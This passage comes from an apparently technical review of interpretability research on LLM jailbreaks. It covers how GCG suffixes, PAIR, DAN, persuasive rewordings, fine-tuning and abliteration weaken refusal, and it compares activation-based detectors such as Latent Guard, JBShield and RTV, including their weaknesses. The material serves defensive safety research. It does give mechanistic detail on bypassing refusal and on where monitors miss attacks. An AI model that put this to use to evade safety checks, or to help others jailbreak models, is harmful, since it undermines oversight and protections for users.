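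The presence of "Sorry" is more informative than that of "Sure". GCG optimizes for openings like "Sure", so that word should rank high whether the suffix works by erasure, disconnection or outweighing. If it works by erasure or disconnection, refusal words should also fade, as they do for harmless prompts. In this example, they remained among the most likely words until the stronger push toward "Sure" prevailed, as expected under outweighing. He et al. comment that such prompts "do not fully deceive" the model.

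This result comes from a single prompt, which the paper presents as typical of some gradient-based attacks. Ranking among the top five words is also a weak measure of strength, because "Sorry" could have scored much lower than it did with the plain request and still outranked thousands of irrelevant words.

### The refusal head and the affirmation head

For a more quantitative measure, He and colleagues applied the lens to the output of each attention head separately:

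refusal score = (head output) · (column for "Sorry") − (head output) · (column for "Sure")

They ranked the heads by this score and looked for the largest gap in the ranking. On Llama-2-7B, one head in layer 21 stood out for pushing toward refusal on harmful prompts, and one in layer 26 for pushing toward affirmation on harmless ones. Vicuna-7B's refusal and affirmation heads were in the same places. The refusal head's output in Llama-2-7B decoded to "sorry" and fragments such as "forg" on harmful prompts, and to greetings on harmless ones.

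The table gives the activity of both heads under GCG, scaled so that 1 is the refusal head's average on plain harmful requests and the affirmation head's average on harmless ones. The shifts, calculated from He and colleagues' figures, show how far the suffix moved each head from its level on plain harmful requests (0 percent) toward its level on harmless ones (100 percent).

| Model | Refusal head | Shift toward harmless | Affirmation head | Shift toward harmless | GCG success rate |
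|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.9997 | 0% | 0.98 | 98% | 24% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.85 | 16% | 1.00 | 100% | 26% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.85 | 34% | 0.76 | 82% | 22% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.99 | 2% | 0.60 | 53% | 66% |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.73 | 30% | 0.99 | 99% | 61% |

When an adversarial suffix was added to a harmful request on Llama-2-7B, the refusal head pushed toward "Sorry" as strongly as it did without the suffix, while the affirmation head became almost as active as on a harmless request. The affirmation head shifted more than the refusal head on all five models, and the refusal head lost some activity on three of them. Overall, affirmation outweighed refusal, and the amount of refusal suppression varied by model.

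He and colleagues summarize their results differently, writing that all the jailbreaks suppress the refusal components and enhance the affirmation components, although they acknowledge that GCG caused no decrease in the refusal head. Their summary fits DeepInception well, which lowered the refusal head's value on Llama-2-7B to 0.10. They also found that GCG lowers the refusal score of the MLP in layer 22. But that score can fall because of a stronger push toward "Sure" or a weaker push toward "Sorry", and this MLP contributes mainly to affirmation.

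The head results warrant some caution because the averages do not separate successful attacks from failed ones, and about three quarters of the GCG attacks on Llama-2-7B failed. If the averages include the failures, the refusal head may have stayed active partly because the model was refusing. That would not explain why the affirmation head was so active, unless that head often becomes active without changing the outcome.

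PAIR's results suggest that the two heads alone do not determine the first word. On Llama-2-7B, PAIR averaged 0.98 for the affirmation head and 0.9997 for the refusal head, nearly identical to GCG's averages, yet the example PAIR prompt decoded only to refusal words. The exact figure of 0.9997 may be unreliable, because one passage also gives it for DeepInception, where the table has 0.0997.

The Vicuna-7B figures are harder to interpret because He and colleagues took each model's pair of words from the probes' directions, which gave "Title" and "Unfortunately" for Vicuna-7B. A head that promotes "Title" is a poor measure of the push toward "Sure". This may be why the affirmation head shifted least on Vicuna-7B, even though GCG succeeded most often on that model.

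### Reconciling the active refusal head with the results on Qwen

On Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues found that the eight heads that write most along the refusal direction wrote much less along it under a suffix. He and colleagues studied Llama-2-7B, and the models may differ. They also chose heads by their effect on two words, while Arditi and colleagues chose them by their effect on the refusal direction. A head that promotes "Sorry" in layer 21 of Llama-2-7B could still attend to the request's tokens, whose activations the suffix cannot change. He and colleagues also used Llama 2's official system prompt, which forbids harmful content. The prompt comes before the request, so the suffix cannot change its activations either.

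The results may conflict less than they seem to. The refusal direction points from the average activation on harmless prompts to the average on harmful ones, so any component that is active on harmless prompts tends to lower the total along it. Suppose one head produces refusal by adding 6 along the direction on harmful prompts and nothing on harmless ones, while another adds −4 on harmless prompts and nothing on harmful ones. A plain harmful request then has a total of 6. If a suffix activates the second head, the total falls by two thirds, to 2, even though the head that produces refusal is as active as before.

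This could explain how suffixes suppress the refusal direction on Llama-2-7B, as Ball and colleagues found, while its refusal head stays active. The affirmation head is in layer 26, so it cannot be responsible if the direction comes from an earlier layer, as Arditi and colleagues' selection rules require. Components in earlier layers would have to write against the direction instead, but He and colleagues found little direct effect on the two words before about layer 20. Their measure could have missed such components, however, because a component can write against the refusal direction without directly promoting "Sure".

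The same reasoning weakens the argument that Yu and colleagues' reset of the refusal component is evidence against outweighing. If a push toward compliance works by subtracting from that component, restoring the component would cancel the push.

### What a "safe" reading at the final token means

Zhao and colleagues object to the usual interpretation of probes at the final token. Since activations at that token group prompts mainly by whether the model accepts them, a jailbreak prompt may resemble harmless prompts only because the model is about to accept both. The training pairs in *JailbreakScope* do not rule this out. Llama-2-7B gave no harmful answers to plain AdvBench requests and presumably answered most of the harmless rewrites, so a probe trained on these pairs could have learned to detect either harm or refusal.

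The objection is strongest in the last layers, where the final token's activation determines the first word of the reply. If a jailbreak makes the model answer immediately, that activation has to favor answering over refusing. A probe that detects acceptance will then label the prompt safe, even if the model still represents it as harmful.

The words that the probes' directions decode to offer a way to test the objection. If a direction represented harm, one might expect words about danger or crime at its harmful end. These are the top five words on Llama-2-7B:

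| Probe | Safe end | Harmful end |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | Sure, certain, Title, argo, isse | I, cannot, eth, Sorry, uvud |
| PCA | certain, Sure, yes, Great, pick | cannot, I, uvud, Mask, td |
| Linear | Yes, TL, erem, ferrer, lemagne | sight, not, som, repeating, short |

Most of the recognizable words for the cluster and PCA probes could begin an answer or a refusal, and none clearly describes harm. These words fit Zhao and colleagues' interpretation better than that of He and colleagues, who take them as confirmation that the directions capture safety.

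The test can support that interpretation but cannot prove it, because the output matrix shows only how a direction affects the next word. The direction could also represent harm in a way that has no effect on the first word. The linear probe was slightly more accurate than the other two but decoded mostly to meaningless fragments, so it may have used something besides the next word. However, a trained classifier also gives less weight to directions in which prompts vary for unrelated reasons, so its weights can look like noise even when it uses the same information as the other probes.

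Readings taken during a reply support Zhao and colleagues more directly. In one example, Llama-2-7B began its reply to an AutoDAN prompt by refusing, then went on to help. The probe gave readings of "harmful" during the refusal and stopped doing so once the model began to answer. The request was just as harmful as before, and the reply had presumably become more harmful, so the probe was probably tracking refusal. The main weakness of this example is that He and colleagues trained the probe on prompts but applied it here to a reply.

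He and colleagues also found that the more confidently the probe labeled a jailbreak safe, the further the activity of the two heads had shifted from refusal to affirmation, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.79 across the five models. These correlations do not help to identify whether the probe's direction represents harm or acceptance, because some correlation would appear in either case. The researchers had chosen the heads for their effect on words taken from that direction, and the heads write to the same residual stream that the probe reads.

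Even if these probes mostly detect acceptance, the final token may still contain information about harm. Base models separate harmful from harmless prompts at this token without having learned to refuse, although style may account for part of the separation. Zhao and colleagues also cite work by Han and others in which harmful and harmless prompts remained separable in deeper layers even when the model had accepted both.

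Results across layers in *Revisiting JBShield* also suggest that the final token represents more than acceptance. On Llama-3-8B, the paper compared suffixed prompts with harmful and harmless ones along a difference in means computed separately for each layer. At layer 18, the suffixed prompts lay near zero, between the two groups. By the final layer, 32, they had moved toward the harmful group.

The neutral position at layer 18 is unsurprising, because the search targeted the activations at that layer. The movement in later layers is more interesting, because the search normally stopped only when the model no longer refused. If the last layer represented only acceptance, these prompts should have moved toward the harmless group. But these suffixes differed from ordinary GCG suffixes, because the search optimized them to suppress the refusal direction and evade a particular detector instead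 of to produce the usual target opening. In that study's strongest setting, only about half of the suffixes produced a harmful answer while evading the detector.

It is also unclear whether any harmfulness information left at the final token could cause a refusal. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment by Siu and others that used only prompts the model had refused, and subtracted the mean activation at this token for harmless prompts from the mean for harmful ones. Since the model refused both groups, the difference should reflect harm more than refusal, and adding it did not reliably make the model refuse. But in Zhao and colleagues' own fine-tuning experiment, the difference between harmful and harmless requests that the model had accepted did cause refusals.

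## How suffixes compare with other jailbreaks, before and during the response

Some successful jailbreaks push the harmfulness score below zero, which makes a positive score on suffixed prompts more informative. If the score stayed positive under every successful jailbreak, it might just be unable to fall that far.

### Persuasive rewordings and templates

Zhao and colleagues applied the score to three kinds of prompt that had jailbroken their models. The table gives the percentage of each kind that scored above zero.

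| Model | Adversarial suffixes | Persuasive rewordings | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100 | 41.6 | 100 |
| Llama 3 | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100 |
| Qwen2 | 100 | 75.0 | 53.5 |

Persuasion turned many scores negative on all three models, most clearly on Llama 2. On that model, 64.7 percent of the safe messages in ToxicChat scored positive, and persuasive rewordings did so less often. On Llama 3 and Qwen2, only 16.5 and 19.9 percent of the safe messages scored positive, so most persuasive rewordings still looked much more harmful than ordinary chat.

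A persuasive rewording replaces the request's own tokens, whereas a suffix comes after them and the causal mask stops it from changing their representations. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a request for a plan to hack a government database becomes a long invitation to a thought exercise about defensive measures. The new version may ask for something less harmful, in which case a lower harmfulness score is partly correct. It also ends with a promise that the discussion is educational, directly before the last message token.

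Their example template describes a character for the model to play and ends with the plain harmful request. The last message token is therefore the end of that request, where a high harmfulness score is unsurprising. An adversarial suffix comes after the request, so if the score was read at the suffix's last token, it was harder for suffixed prompts to keep a positive score than for templates of this kind. Unlike a suffix, text placed before a request can change the activations at the request's own tokens, which may be why almost half of the templates scored negative on Qwen2.

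### The angle between the two directions

*HARC* measured how far apart the harmfulness and refusal directions are at each layer. It computed both directions at the same two token positions that Zhao and colleagues used, from 300 harmful AdvBench requests and 300 harmless prompts from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between the directions peaks near layer 12 and falls through the late layers. By layer 27 of 32, the directions are close to perpendicular. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the cosine similarity stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the model, an angle of roughly 80 to 87 degrees, and rises sharply only at layer 28, the last.

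The angle determines how well a measurement can separate harmfulness from refusal. If an attack moves an activation a distance c along the refusal direction, the reading along the harmfulness direction changes too:

change in harmfulness reading = c × cos(angle between the directions)

Near layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, an attack that affected only refusal would also appear to make the model judge the request as less harmful. Measuring suffixes along a refusal direction from the middle layers of such a model therefore can't show whether they erase the harmfulness judgment or disconnect it from refusal. Late layers are better suited to this question.

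*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) offers one possible reason for the late separation. It compared 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with their chat versions. At each layer, it used a logit-lens score to measure how much the attention and MLP outputs favored refusal words over compliance words, and how much more they did so for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. Chat training strengthened this effect in the MLPs in all 18 pairs. The last quarter of the layers contributed a median of 23 percent of the MLPs' positive effect before chat training and 64 percent after it.

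Probes on the attention outputs could already distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in the base models, especially in early layers, and further training did not systematically improve their accuracy. If information about harm arrives early through attention and the MLPs produce refusal late, the two directions are most likely to differ in late layers. But the logit lens is also most reliable in late layers, so the measure may miss some refusal signals that form earlier. This explanation also doesn't account for Qwen-2.5-7B, where the directions are far apart in almost every layer.

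### Where each attack falls on the plane

*HARC* plots harmfulness on one axis and refusal on the other, and includes only attack prompts that succeeded. At layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, plain harmful requests are high on both axes and harmless ones are low on both. As described earlier, DAN lowers only refusal, CodeAttack lowers both, and PAIR makes harmfulness negative while refusal stays active.

The pattern for PAIR conflicts with the paper's own summary, which describes successful attacks as suppressing the refusal direction, but it agrees with one result from He and colleagues. On Llama-2-7B, they found the refusal head fully active under PAIR, and their final-token probe labeled PAIR prompts harmful in the last layers. If that probe mostly detected refusal, as Zhao and colleagues argue, both studies found an active refusal signal under PAIR. PAIR also shows that a refusal signal can be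 present when an attack succeeds, as the outweighing account requires.

PAIR's negative harmfulness reading is harder to interpret. *HARC* attributes it to rewriting that makes requests resemble educational or safety-minded questions. But the reading is negative at almost every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and is among the strongest at layers 0 to 4. The paper numbers the layers of this 32-layer model from 0 to 32, so layer 0 presumably holds the starting vectors, each of which depends only on its own token. A reading at that layer can therefore depend only on the message's last token. Some of PAIR's apparent loss of harmfulness may come from punctuation or wording rather than from how the model understands the request.

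The regions are also less distinct on Qwen-2.5-7B. CodeAttack overlaps with harmless prompts there too, but DAN and PAIR both have moderate to high readings on both axes, with DAN closer to plain harmful requests. The attacks still differ from one another, but assigning each attack a separate mechanism fits Llama much better than Qwen.

The researchers left GCG out because Arditi and colleagues had already analyzed it. That analysis covered one suffix on one small model and measured the refusal direction but not harmfulness. Ball and colleagues found the same drop in refusal with many more suffixes, and Zhao and colleagues' scores suggest that harmfulness stays positive. Together these results would put suffixes near DAN. Measurements by He and colleagues on Llama-2-7B would put at least some suffixed prompts higher on the refusal axis, closer to plain harmful requests. Both placements are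 inferences that combine different models, layers and suffixes.

### Harmfulness while the model writes its answer

The prompt is only part of what the model processes. As it writes a reply, each new token can attend to the reply so far as well as to the prompt. *HARC* therefore defines two more directions from averages over the first 32 tokens of a reply:

harmfulness in the reply = (mean over harmful answers) − (mean over benign answers)

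refusal in the reply = (mean over refusals) − (mean over harmful answers)

The researchers obtained harmful answers from models that normally refuse by ablating the refusal direction while the models wrote. Comparing harmful answers with benign answers, and refusals with harmful answers, separates harmfulness from refusal better than the usual comparison of harmful and harmless prompts. Harmful and benign answers both comply, so refusal should not distinguish them, and refusals and harmful answers both respond to harmful requests.

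The harmfulness reading rose again during the reply, even under attacks that had lowered it in the prompt. Replies to DAN and PAIR prompts clustered with replies to plain harmful requests, with high readings on both axes. Replies to CodeAttack prompts had only moderate readings but were still distinct from benign replies. The researchers conclude that the model recognizes harmful content while producing it, and that the refusal signal returns too late to change the course of the reply.

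The high refusal reading may be partly due to the angle between the two directions. The mean over harmful answers enters their formulas with opposite signs, which by itself would tend to make their cosine negative. But at layer 27, the researchers found a cosine of 0.27 on Llama and 0.69 on Qwen. A positive cosine means that harmful answers lie partway from benign answers to refusals, so a harmful answer will have a higher reading than a benign one along the refusal direction even if the model is not close to refusing.

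The plots also show each kind of prompt at the reply token where its reading peaks. This choice is reasonable if attacks express harm at different points, but it makes the signal look stronger and steadier than it would at a fixed position. At layer 27 of Qwen, the harmfulness direction in the reply has a cosine similarity of only 0.31 with the one in the prompt, so the signal in the reply is largely a different one. It may represent the harmfulness of the answer, which the model can read from its own text, and be weak evidence of how the model had represented the request.

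A separate team found a similar signal without using directions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, had noticed that jailbroken models sometimes add a disclaimer after a harmful answer. They paused replies partway through, inserted the words "Note that this is", and measured how readily the model would continue with "illegal and unethical":

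loss = −(average log probability of the tokens in "illegal and unethical")

A low loss means the model finds the disclaimer likely. On an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the losses for harmful and benign replies overlapped when the team checked only at the end of the reply. The lowest loss from checks during the reply separated the two groups much better. In an example using ReNeLLM, the check worked best just after the harmful content appeared and much less well later.

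Zhao, Wang and colleagues interpret this as the model's tendency to continue fluently outweighing a safety signal. Their measurements are better evidence for the signal than for that explanation, because the team did not test whether weakening the tendency to continue would bring refusals back. The disclaimer is also about the answer, so a model that had misjudged the request could still assign it a high probability.

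### What to expect in replies to suffixed prompts

These results suggest that harmfulness should become readable soon after a model starts a harmful answer to a suffixed prompt, because the reply's tokens can attend to both the harmful text already written and the intact request. The suffix probably interferes little at that stage, since Ben-Tov and colleagues found that blocking the reply's attention to it rarely stopped an attack.

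There appears to be no direct test of this prediction on GCG suffixes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues used seven attacks, including AutoDAN and PAIR but not GCG. The closest evidence is that Leong and colleagues' defense worked against AmpleGCG. This implies that many replies carried a signal the defense could detect, though not one that separates harmfulness from refusal.

Even if a test confirmed the prediction, it would do little to decide between erasure, disconnection and outweighing, because all three allow the model to recognize harmful text once it has written some. A reading at the first word would be more useful, because when the model has written only "Sure", the reply contains nothing harmful and any harmfulness signal must come from the prompt. Comparing that reading with the one for harmless requests that carry the same suffix would control for the suffix itself. *HARC*'s average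 over 32 tokens is unsuitable for this because it mixes the opening words with the content that follows.

In models that reason before answering, the harmfulness and refusal signals could also change during the reasoning. Weng and colleagues gave ordinary harmful prompts to six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models and found that harmfulness remained readable throughout the reasoning, though less clearly than at its start and end. The MLPs' push toward refusal stayed weak a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, then jumped at the start of the answer. In the smaller chat models that most studies used, a suffix has most of its effect at the template tokens right after it. In a reasoning model, refusal may form hundreds of tokens later, after the model has had many opportunities to return to the request. A suffix found by optimizing the first words after the prompt might therefore work less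 well on such a model, but these measurements do not test that.

### Models whose weights have changed

An attacker who has a model's weights can change them to make the model comply, without altering the prompt. This is a useful comparison with suffixes because changing the weights can alter the activations at every token, including those of the request, which a suffix cannot change.

The harmfulness score barely moved when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. The researchers had steered the models away from refusal and used their answers as training data. Because the models could already write such text, learning to produce it may require only a small change. The result also fits Weng and colleagues' finding that harmfulness is readable before safety training begins, since undoing that training need not remove information that was already there.

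A harmfulness score measures readable information, however, and a model might still fail to call a request harmful when asked. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They made each model comply in three ways:

- supervised fine-tuning on 64 harmful requests with harmful answers
- reinforcement learning, in which another model scored the answers and gave higher rewards for stronger violations of a safety policy
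- abliteration, which edits the weights so that selected parts of the model can no longer write along a refusal direction

All three methods brought harmful compliance close to the maximum. Kabir and Tiganj then asked each model to rate harmful requests on how far they violated policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse them, and how much actionable harmful guidance they sought. Each model answered with a letter that stood for a number, and the researchers measured each letter's probability. This avoids a weakness of asking for "Certainly" or "No", because a letter expresses neither agreement nor refusal.

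Whether a compliant model still labels harmful requests as violations depends on how it became compliant. After reinforcement learning, Llama and Qwen both rated these requests as violations about as strongly as the original models did. After supervised fine-tuning, the ratings fell sharply in both models. After abliteration, they stayed near the maximum in Llama but fell to an intermediate level in Qwen.

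The reinforcement learning result is a clear case of a model complying with requests it correctly rates as harmful, with two reservations. The ratings covered only harmful requests, so a model that rated everything high would have scored just as well. The reward also rose with the severity of the violation, so training may have encouraged the model to keep track of what the policy forbids, an effect that an optimized suffix does not have.

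Much of the collapse after supervised fine-tuning, which seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, may be general damage to the model. On Llama, accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 76.9 to 2.4 percent, and the score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 68.3 to zero. Qwen kept most of its mathematical ability but dropped from 68.9 to 24.9 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. A model in this state may fail to choose a sensible letter on the rating questions even if harmfulness can still be read from its activations. The learning rate was also a hundred times higher than for reinforcement learning, and Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference. None of these studies applied both the harmfulness score and the rating questions to the same fine-tuned model, so the disagreement remains open.

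Kabir and Tiganj also told the models to consider whether a request was unsafe before answering. On a 1-to-5 scale, this cut the harmfulness of the reinforcement-trained models' answers from 5.0 to 1.0 on Qwen and from 5.0 to 2.7 on Llama. The researchers describe the fine-tuned models as almost insensitive to the instruction. That is fair for Qwen, whose score fell only from 4.8 to 4.1, but not for Llama, whose score fell from 4.9 to 2.5, slightly more than after reinforcement learning. Given the damage to the fine-tuned Llama, some of its lower scores may reflect incoherent answers.

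Abliteration is the most direct comparison with suffixes because both reduce the model's activations along the refusal direction. Removing that direction hardly changed Llama's harmfulness ratings, so Llama can recognize harmful requests without it. Qwen's ratings fell, which suggests that its refusal direction carries some information about harm, or that the edit disturbed something else the ratings depend on. A suffix that only suppressed the refusal direction would therefore leave the stated judgment almost intact on Llama but weaken it on Qwen.

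The researchers then restored the original model's component along the refusal direction. Refusals largely returned in the abliterated models, returned only partly in those trained with reinforcement learning, and did not return in those trained with supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement-trained models had kept much more of that component before this intervention, so their compliance must depend partly on something other than a missing refusal signal. When Yu and colleagues restored the same kind of component under GCG, attack success fell sharply. In this respect, a model given a suffixed prompt resembles an abliterated model more than a reinforcement-trained one.

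## Detectors that read the harmfulness signal

If a model's activations still mark a request as harmful after an attack has stopped the refusal, a monitor that reads those activations could block the request anyway. A monitor can act on information that the model itself doesn't use, so this proposal doesn't depend on whether the harmfulness direction causes refusals, or on whether a suffix disconnects refusal or outweighs it. The monitor does need to detect harmful messages without flagging many innocent users, and to keep working on kinds of message absent from its training data.

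Against suffixes, a monitor might succeed even if erasure is the right account. The causal mask keeps the request's own activations unchanged, so a monitor can look for harm there. It doesn't have to know where the request ends. Suppose a probe with weights w scores every token of the message and keeps the highest score:

monitor score = max over message tokens j of (w · h_j)

Appending a suffix adds new token scores without changing the earlier ones, so the maximum can rise but not fall. If this monitor flags a request on its own, it also flags the request with any suffix attached. Whether the harmfulness signal persists after the request therefore matters mostly for monitors that read a single later token. The drawback of using the maximum is that every extra token in a harmless message is another chance of a false alarm.

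### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned their harmfulness score into a single-token detector called Latent Guard. They ran 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples through the model they wanted to protect to get the two averages used in the score. Latent Guard flags any new message with a positive score. It uses activations that the model already computes while reading the message, so it can flag the message before the reply begins and without a second model.

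They compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to classify text as safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each detector classified correctly, with Latent Guard before the slash and Llama Guard 3 after it. Llama Guard 3's results differ between rows because each chat model had its own test prompts, chosen by how that model responded to them.

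| Protected model | Persuasive rewordings | Templates | Refused harmless requests | Accepted harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 41.6 / 0.0 | 100 / 76.0 | 100 / 84.4 | 93.9 / 45.5 |
| Llama 3 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 100 / 50.0 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 59.3 / 37.3 |
| Qwen2 | 75.0 / 17.8 | 53.5 / 91.4 | 91.6 / 50.0 | 54.6 / 59.4 |

Latent Guard did better than Llama Guard 3 in ten of the twelve comparisons, and both exceptions were on Qwen2. Its lead was largest on persuasive rewordings, though Llama Guard 3 may have been partly correct in labeling the milder ones as safe.

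The last column is the most direct test of the proposal, because these requests contain no jailbreak and the model still failed to refuse them. Latent Guard recognized nearly all of them on Llama 2 but little more than half on the two newer models. Overlap between the sources of the test requests and the examples used to compute the averages may have helped it. The accepted harmful requests came from Sorry-Bench, and the examples behind the harmful average could include other Sorry-Bench requests. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, which also supplied part of the harmless average. Some of the test sets may also be very small. If the researchers cut off decimals instead of rounding, the scores of 78.5 and 50.0 on Llama 3 would fit 11 and 7 correct out of 14, and the scores of 91.6 and 50.0 on Qwen2 would fit 11 and 6 out of 12.

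For adversarial suffixes, Latent Guard has no clear advantage in accuracy. The harmfulness score was positive for 91 to 100 percent of suffixed prompts, as described earlier, but Llama Guard 3 also caught between 97.8 and 100 percent of them. The attacker optimizes the suffix against the chat model, and the request before the suffix is still in plain words that a separate classifier can classify. These results contradict *Revisiting JBShield*, which describes text classifiers such as Llama Guard as blind to meaningless suffixes. Latent Guard does avoid running a second model on every message.

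### Messages unlike the training examples

Latent Guard did much worse on data less similar to its 200 examples. The next table shows its results on ToxicChat, the collection of real user messages. Random guessing would score 50 in the last column.

| Detector | Safe messages passed (%) | Unsafe messages flagged (%) | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 92.6 | 47.2 | 70 |
| Latent Guard on Llama 3 | 83.5 | 31.7 | 58 |
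| Latent Guard on Qwen2 | 80.1 | 34.0 | 57 |
| Latent Guard on Llama 2 | 35.3 | 72.7 | 54 |

These error rates would make the detector unusable by itself, because most real messages are harmless. If 100 of every 100,000 messages were harmful, Latent Guard, with the Llama 3 figures, would catch about 32 of them but also flag about 16,500 harmless messages. Roughly one flag in 500 would be correct.

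Zhao and colleagues also tested Latent Guard on an OpenAI moderation dataset with eight categories of harmful text. Depending on the category, it flagged 20 to 51 percent of the harmful entries on Qwen2 and 25 to 53 percent on Llama 3, compared with 50 to 94 percent for Llama Guard 3. On Llama 2 it flagged 80 to 94 percent. They suggest that Llama 2 generalizes better because it represents different kinds of harm more similarly. But given its false alarms on ToxicChat, Latent Guard may just flag most unfamiliar text on Llama 2.

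Adding about 50 harmful examples from the moderation dataset to Latent Guard's harmful average raised detection to 83–95 percent on Qwen2 and 83–96 percent on Llama 3. These results cover only harmful entries, and the researchers give no false-positive rate. Many entries in this dataset are comments or rants, whereas Latent Guard's original examples are requests. The added examples could have moved the harmful average toward rants in general, in which case harmless rants would also score higher.

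Zhao and colleagues mention 50 examples from the sexual content category as an instance of what they added, which makes this more plausible. If those examples alone raised the detection of violent content on Qwen2 from 37 to 88 percent, they probably taught the detector more about the dataset's format than about violence.

### What probes learn from their training data

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, examined this kind of failure in seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained probes on the activation of a prompt's last token, mostly in the last layer. The probes were at least 98 percent accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. The researchers then trained probes on Alpaca and one of two sets of harmful prompts, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on AdvBench and HarmBench. These probes recognized 0 to 43 percent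 of the harmful requests. Probes on the first or middle layers of three of the models failed in much the same way.

A probe that misses every harmful request in a new dataset has probably learned a feature other than harmfulness, possibly grammar. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, whereas Alpaca and AdvBench consist largely of commands. A probe trained to separate ForbiddenQuestions from Alpaca could do well by labeling questions harmful and commands harmless, but it would then label almost everything in AdvBench harmless.

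Wang and colleagues tested for such surface cues more directly. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests correctly labeled only 8 to 37 percent of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, accuracy on three models rose to between 83 and 100 percent, so the probes had evidently relied more on phrasing than on subject. Single words also mattered, and the probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless XSTest questions, such as how to "kill a Python process". A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases, without access to a language model, was 84 to 100 percent accurate on the familiar datasets, so high accuracy there does not require a representation of harm.

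These results show what the probes learned, which may be less than what the activations contain. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were safe, they answered correctly for 96.5 to 100 percent of them. If harm and certain phrasing always occur together in the training data, a probe can fit the data using either one. Matched pairs, like the harmful requests and harmless rewrites that He and colleagues used, remove some of these shortcuts.

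Latent Guard could have the same problem, because its harmful examples came mainly from AdvBench and JailbreakBench and many of its harmless ones came from Alpaca. The positive harmfulness scores of suffixed prompts are also in doubt, since adding a suffix doesn't change the phrasing of the original request.

Asking the model to classify the input can make a probe somewhat better at detecting malicious prompts. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to start its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activation at the end of this instruction, which is then discarded so that it doesn't affect the reply to the user. They trained the probe on all but one of their datasets at a time and tested it on the one left out. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen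 malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Over nine datasets with malicious prompts, the instruction raised AUC by an average of 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B, where AUC was already close to its maximum.

The gain hardly depended on whether the instruction mentioned harm. An instruction to classify the input as "A" or "B", with neither label defined, raised the AUC by 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points. On Gemma, the classification instruction also helped a direction learned from some datasets transfer to others, raising the AUC from 0.74 to 0.93. David and Fomin, of the security company Zenity, do not claim that their probe reads harmfulness itself. The instruction's position could help with suffixed prompts, because its tokens come after the suffix and can attend directly to the intact request. But a GCG suffix would compete for the same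 attention, so this use would need its own test.

### Combining two concepts, or fifteen readings

A detector aimed only at jailbreaks can avoid some false alarms by requiring a second sign besides harm. JBShield, the detector that *Revisiting JBShield* reexamines, uses two directions in the last token's activations. The "toxic" direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the "jailbreak" direction separates jailbreak prompts from the same harmful requests without the jailbreak. Each is the single direction that accounts for most of the paired differences in activations between its two groups, at a layer where those groups are least alike. JBShield flags a prompt only if it exceeds the thresholds for both directions. It therefore lets through plain harmful requests, which the model should refuse by itself, and odd but harmless text that doesn't activate the toxic direction.

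JBShield relies on a jailbroken model still representing the prompt as harmful. It could not flag a prompt if the suffix removed all trace of the toxic concept at the last token. But a direction between harmful and harmless prompts at that token may mostly track refusal, as Zhao and colleagues argue, and suffixes suppress that signal. JBShield also needs a separate jailbreak direction for each family of attack, so the defender in effect has to know which attack to expect.

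*Revisiting JBShield* proposes a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification, or RTV, that drops the toxic concept altogether. It measures a prompt's cosine similarity with the refusal direction at several layers and token positions, which gives a profile of 15 numbers. It then computes how unusual the profile is, using a measure called the Mahalanobis distance:

distance² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

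Here x is the prompt's profile, μ is the average profile of ordinary prompts, and Σ describes how much each of the 15 numbers varies among those prompts and how they vary together. Suppose the similarities at two layers are always both high or both low in ordinary prompts. A prompt with a high value at one layer and a low value at the other is then far from the average, even though each value alone is normal.

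RTV needs only ordinary harmful and harmless prompts for calibration, not jailbreak examples. The larger median distance reported earlier for suffixed prompts suggests that they stand out because they don't resemble either group. On Llama-3-8B, RTV reached an AUC of 0.99 against suffixes optimized to evade JBShield.

An AUROC does not measure how many attacks a detector catches at a tolerable rate of false alarms. If every attack scored higher than exactly 99 percent of ordinary prompts, the AUROC would be 0.99, but a threshold that flagged only 0.1 percent of ordinary prompts would catch no attacks. David and Fomin, for example, say that their detection at a 1 percent false-positive rate is in the range of an earlier probe that caught 43 percent.

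RTV also works without reading harmfulness. It detects unusual disturbances in the refusal signal, which could occur whether the suffix erased the harmfulness judgment or left it intact. A harmless request with a suffix might look just as unusual. RTV's success is therefore evidence that suffixes disturb the refusal signal in a recognizable way, but not that the harmfulness judgment survives them.

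### Probes in deployed systems

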